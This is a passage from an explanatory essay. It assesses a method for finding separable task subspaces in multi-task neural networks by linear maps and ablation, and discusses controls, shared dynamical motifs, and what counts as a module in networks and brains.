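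The search therefore does not produce double dissociations from arbitrary labels. But ablating a small random subspace, like ablating random neurons, usually does little harm, so the index will be near zero whatever the network is like. A stricter control would pool the directions in the two learned subspaces, divide them at random into two new subspaces and ablate those. The new subspaces would matter as much to the network overall as the learned ones, and only the division of the directions would differ.

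Saha and colleagues report no test on untrained networks. An untrained network cannot do either task, so ablation cannot impair its performance, but a researcher could leave the recurrent connections random and train only the output connections. If the search then found an equally high index, the separation might come from the inputs, which include a different signal for each task, rather than from learning in the recurrent connections. Driscoll and colleagues compared trained and untrained networks, though not by ablating subspaces. Trained networks resembled each other more than they resembled untrained ones in which tasks engaged similar units, so learning evidently contributes to this pattern.

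The missing control matters because *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) found that untrained language models can appear to follow a particular procedure for completing a sentence with the name of one of two people. The researchers transformed a model's activity, replaced part of the result with its value from another sentence, and checked whether the answer changed as it would under that procedure. With a flexible non-linear transformation, models with random weights matched the procedure almost perfectly, even on sentences that the researchers had not used to train the transformation. They also proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, some transformation will match any network to any procedure.

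Linear transformations did not have this problem, since they came close to a perfect match only in a fully trained model that could do the task. This is a good reason for Saha and colleagues to use only linear maps. Another is that each unit in a network begins by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can read off a direction in one step. The limit on stretching also matters, because without it a map could separate directions that are almost parallel. Some of the maps for vision models had condition numbers around 10,000, but Saha and colleagues found good separation across a wide range of values, including much lower ones.

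### When tasks share their parts

The search also found no double dissociations where none should exist. Saha and colleagues paired the task of reporting the stronger of two stimuli with a version that has a delay between them. The delayed version requires everything the simple one does, plus memory, so a lesion could impair memory and spare the simple task, but no lesion should impair the simple task and spare the delayed one. They also paired the simple task with a version in which the network must ignore a second kind of stimulus.

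| Relation between the two tasks | Highest index with tanh | Highest index with softplus |
|---|---|---|
| No shared computation | 0.472 | 0.704 |
| One task contains the other | 0.000 | 0.052 |
| Shared core with an added requirement | 0.002 | 0.048 |

These are the highest values for linear maps across all the subspace sizes and stretching limits that Saha and colleagues tried. If the search could create a double dissociation wherever it was applied, it should have created one here too.

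The low values for overlapping tasks fit Driscoll and colleagues' account of how such networks work. They trained networks on 15 tasks and looked for fixed points, states where activity stops changing. A group of fixed points can do a particular job. For example, a ring of stable fixed points, one for each direction, can hold a direction in memory after the stimulus has gone. Driscoll and colleagues call such a group, together with the activity around it, a dynamical motif.

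To find out whether two tasks share a motif, they gave the network a mixture of the two tasks' input signals:

input = (1 − α) · input for task 1 + α · input for task 2

Driscoll and colleagues raised α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and followed the fixed points. They concluded that the tasks share the motif if the points moved smoothly from their positions in task 1 to their positions in task 2. A sudden jump suggested separate motifs, although the points might have moved smoothly along another path between the inputs.

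By this test, tasks that require responding towards a remembered stimulus and tasks that require responding away from it use the same ring. Networks nearly ten times as large, trained without noise, still shared motifs, so the sharing does not come from a shortage of units. Some tasks did have their own motifs. Shared motifs also explain why ablating one cluster of units had impaired the whole group of delayed-response tasks, since the cluster carried a motif that they all use.

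Driscoll and colleagues also tested reuse by teaching a network a new task. They first trained it on two tasks, one that required reversing an immediately available stimulus direction and one that required remembering a direction. They then trained only the input signal for a third task, which combined reversal with memory, and froze everything else. The network learned the third task about as quickly as one that had practised all 14 other tasks. Networks that hadn't practised reversal learned much more slowly or failed.

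Similar activity alone would have been weaker evidence of sharing. *Disentangling Computation in Multi-Task Neural Networks with the Green's Operator* (2026) describes two small networks that go through exactly the same states from the same starting point, although only one has a connection from unit y to unit x. Disturbing y changes x only in the network with that connection. Researchers therefore have to disturb a network to find out how its parts affect one another. Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025) also found evidence of sharing in brains. In *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, they trained monkeys to switch between three related tasks and found that the same subspaces carried relevant information in several of them.

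The subspace that Saha and colleagues found for reporting the stronger stimulus probably also serves the other tasks that compare stimuli, which would explain why those tasks did not separate from it. If so, "comparison subspace" would be a more accurate label than the name of the task used to find it, which is too narrow. Retesting the network on all 11 tasks after each ablation would show which tasks need each subspace.

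In the motion and colour networks, ablating the activity outside both subspaces lowered accuracy on both tasks from 87 to about 72 per cent. The two tasks therefore depend on a shared component as well as on separable ones.

### Whether a subspace is a module

Saha and colleagues conclude that networks without specialised units often have modules, and that earlier methods looked for them along the wrong axes. A thought experiment supports this conclusion. If two groups of units in a layer serve two tasks, we can rotate the layer's activity and adjust the outgoing connections to undo the rotation. The network behaves exactly as before, but every unit may now contribute to both tasks. It would be odd to say that the two functions had merged, since the only change is in which combinations of units carry them.

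The other reading is that Saha and colleagues have loosened the definition of "module" so far that most networks qualify. Geometry gives this reading some support. In a space of 256 dimensions, two randomly chosen sets of 15 directions almost never overlap, so some invertible map can nearly always put them in separate blocks. Two random directions are also typically about four degrees from a right angle. A large network could therefore keep two unrelated tasks apart just because it has so many dimensions, even if it had no tendency to form modules.

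In the motion and colour networks, only the general linear map produced a double dissociation. Permutations and rotations did not, with subspaces of any size from 2 to 50 dimensions. The definition therefore still excludes some cases, and even its loosest form does so, since networks failed it when their tasks overlapped. But when the tasks shared no computation, both kinds of network passed the loosest form. At that level, the index is a better measure of how much two tasks have in common than of whether a network is modular.

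Which interpretation is right depends on the sense of "module". A subspace can perform its own part of the computation, as Coltheart's sense requires, but it is not a module in the anatomical sense because it is not a separate group of units. This matters for patients because injuries destroy cells, not directions. If a brain separated two abilities only by direction, as in the two-unit example, losing cells would damage both. Separate subspaces alone therefore cannot explain why KT and WB lost different abilities. Their injuries must also have affected cells, connections or signals that mattered more to one kind of reading than to the other.
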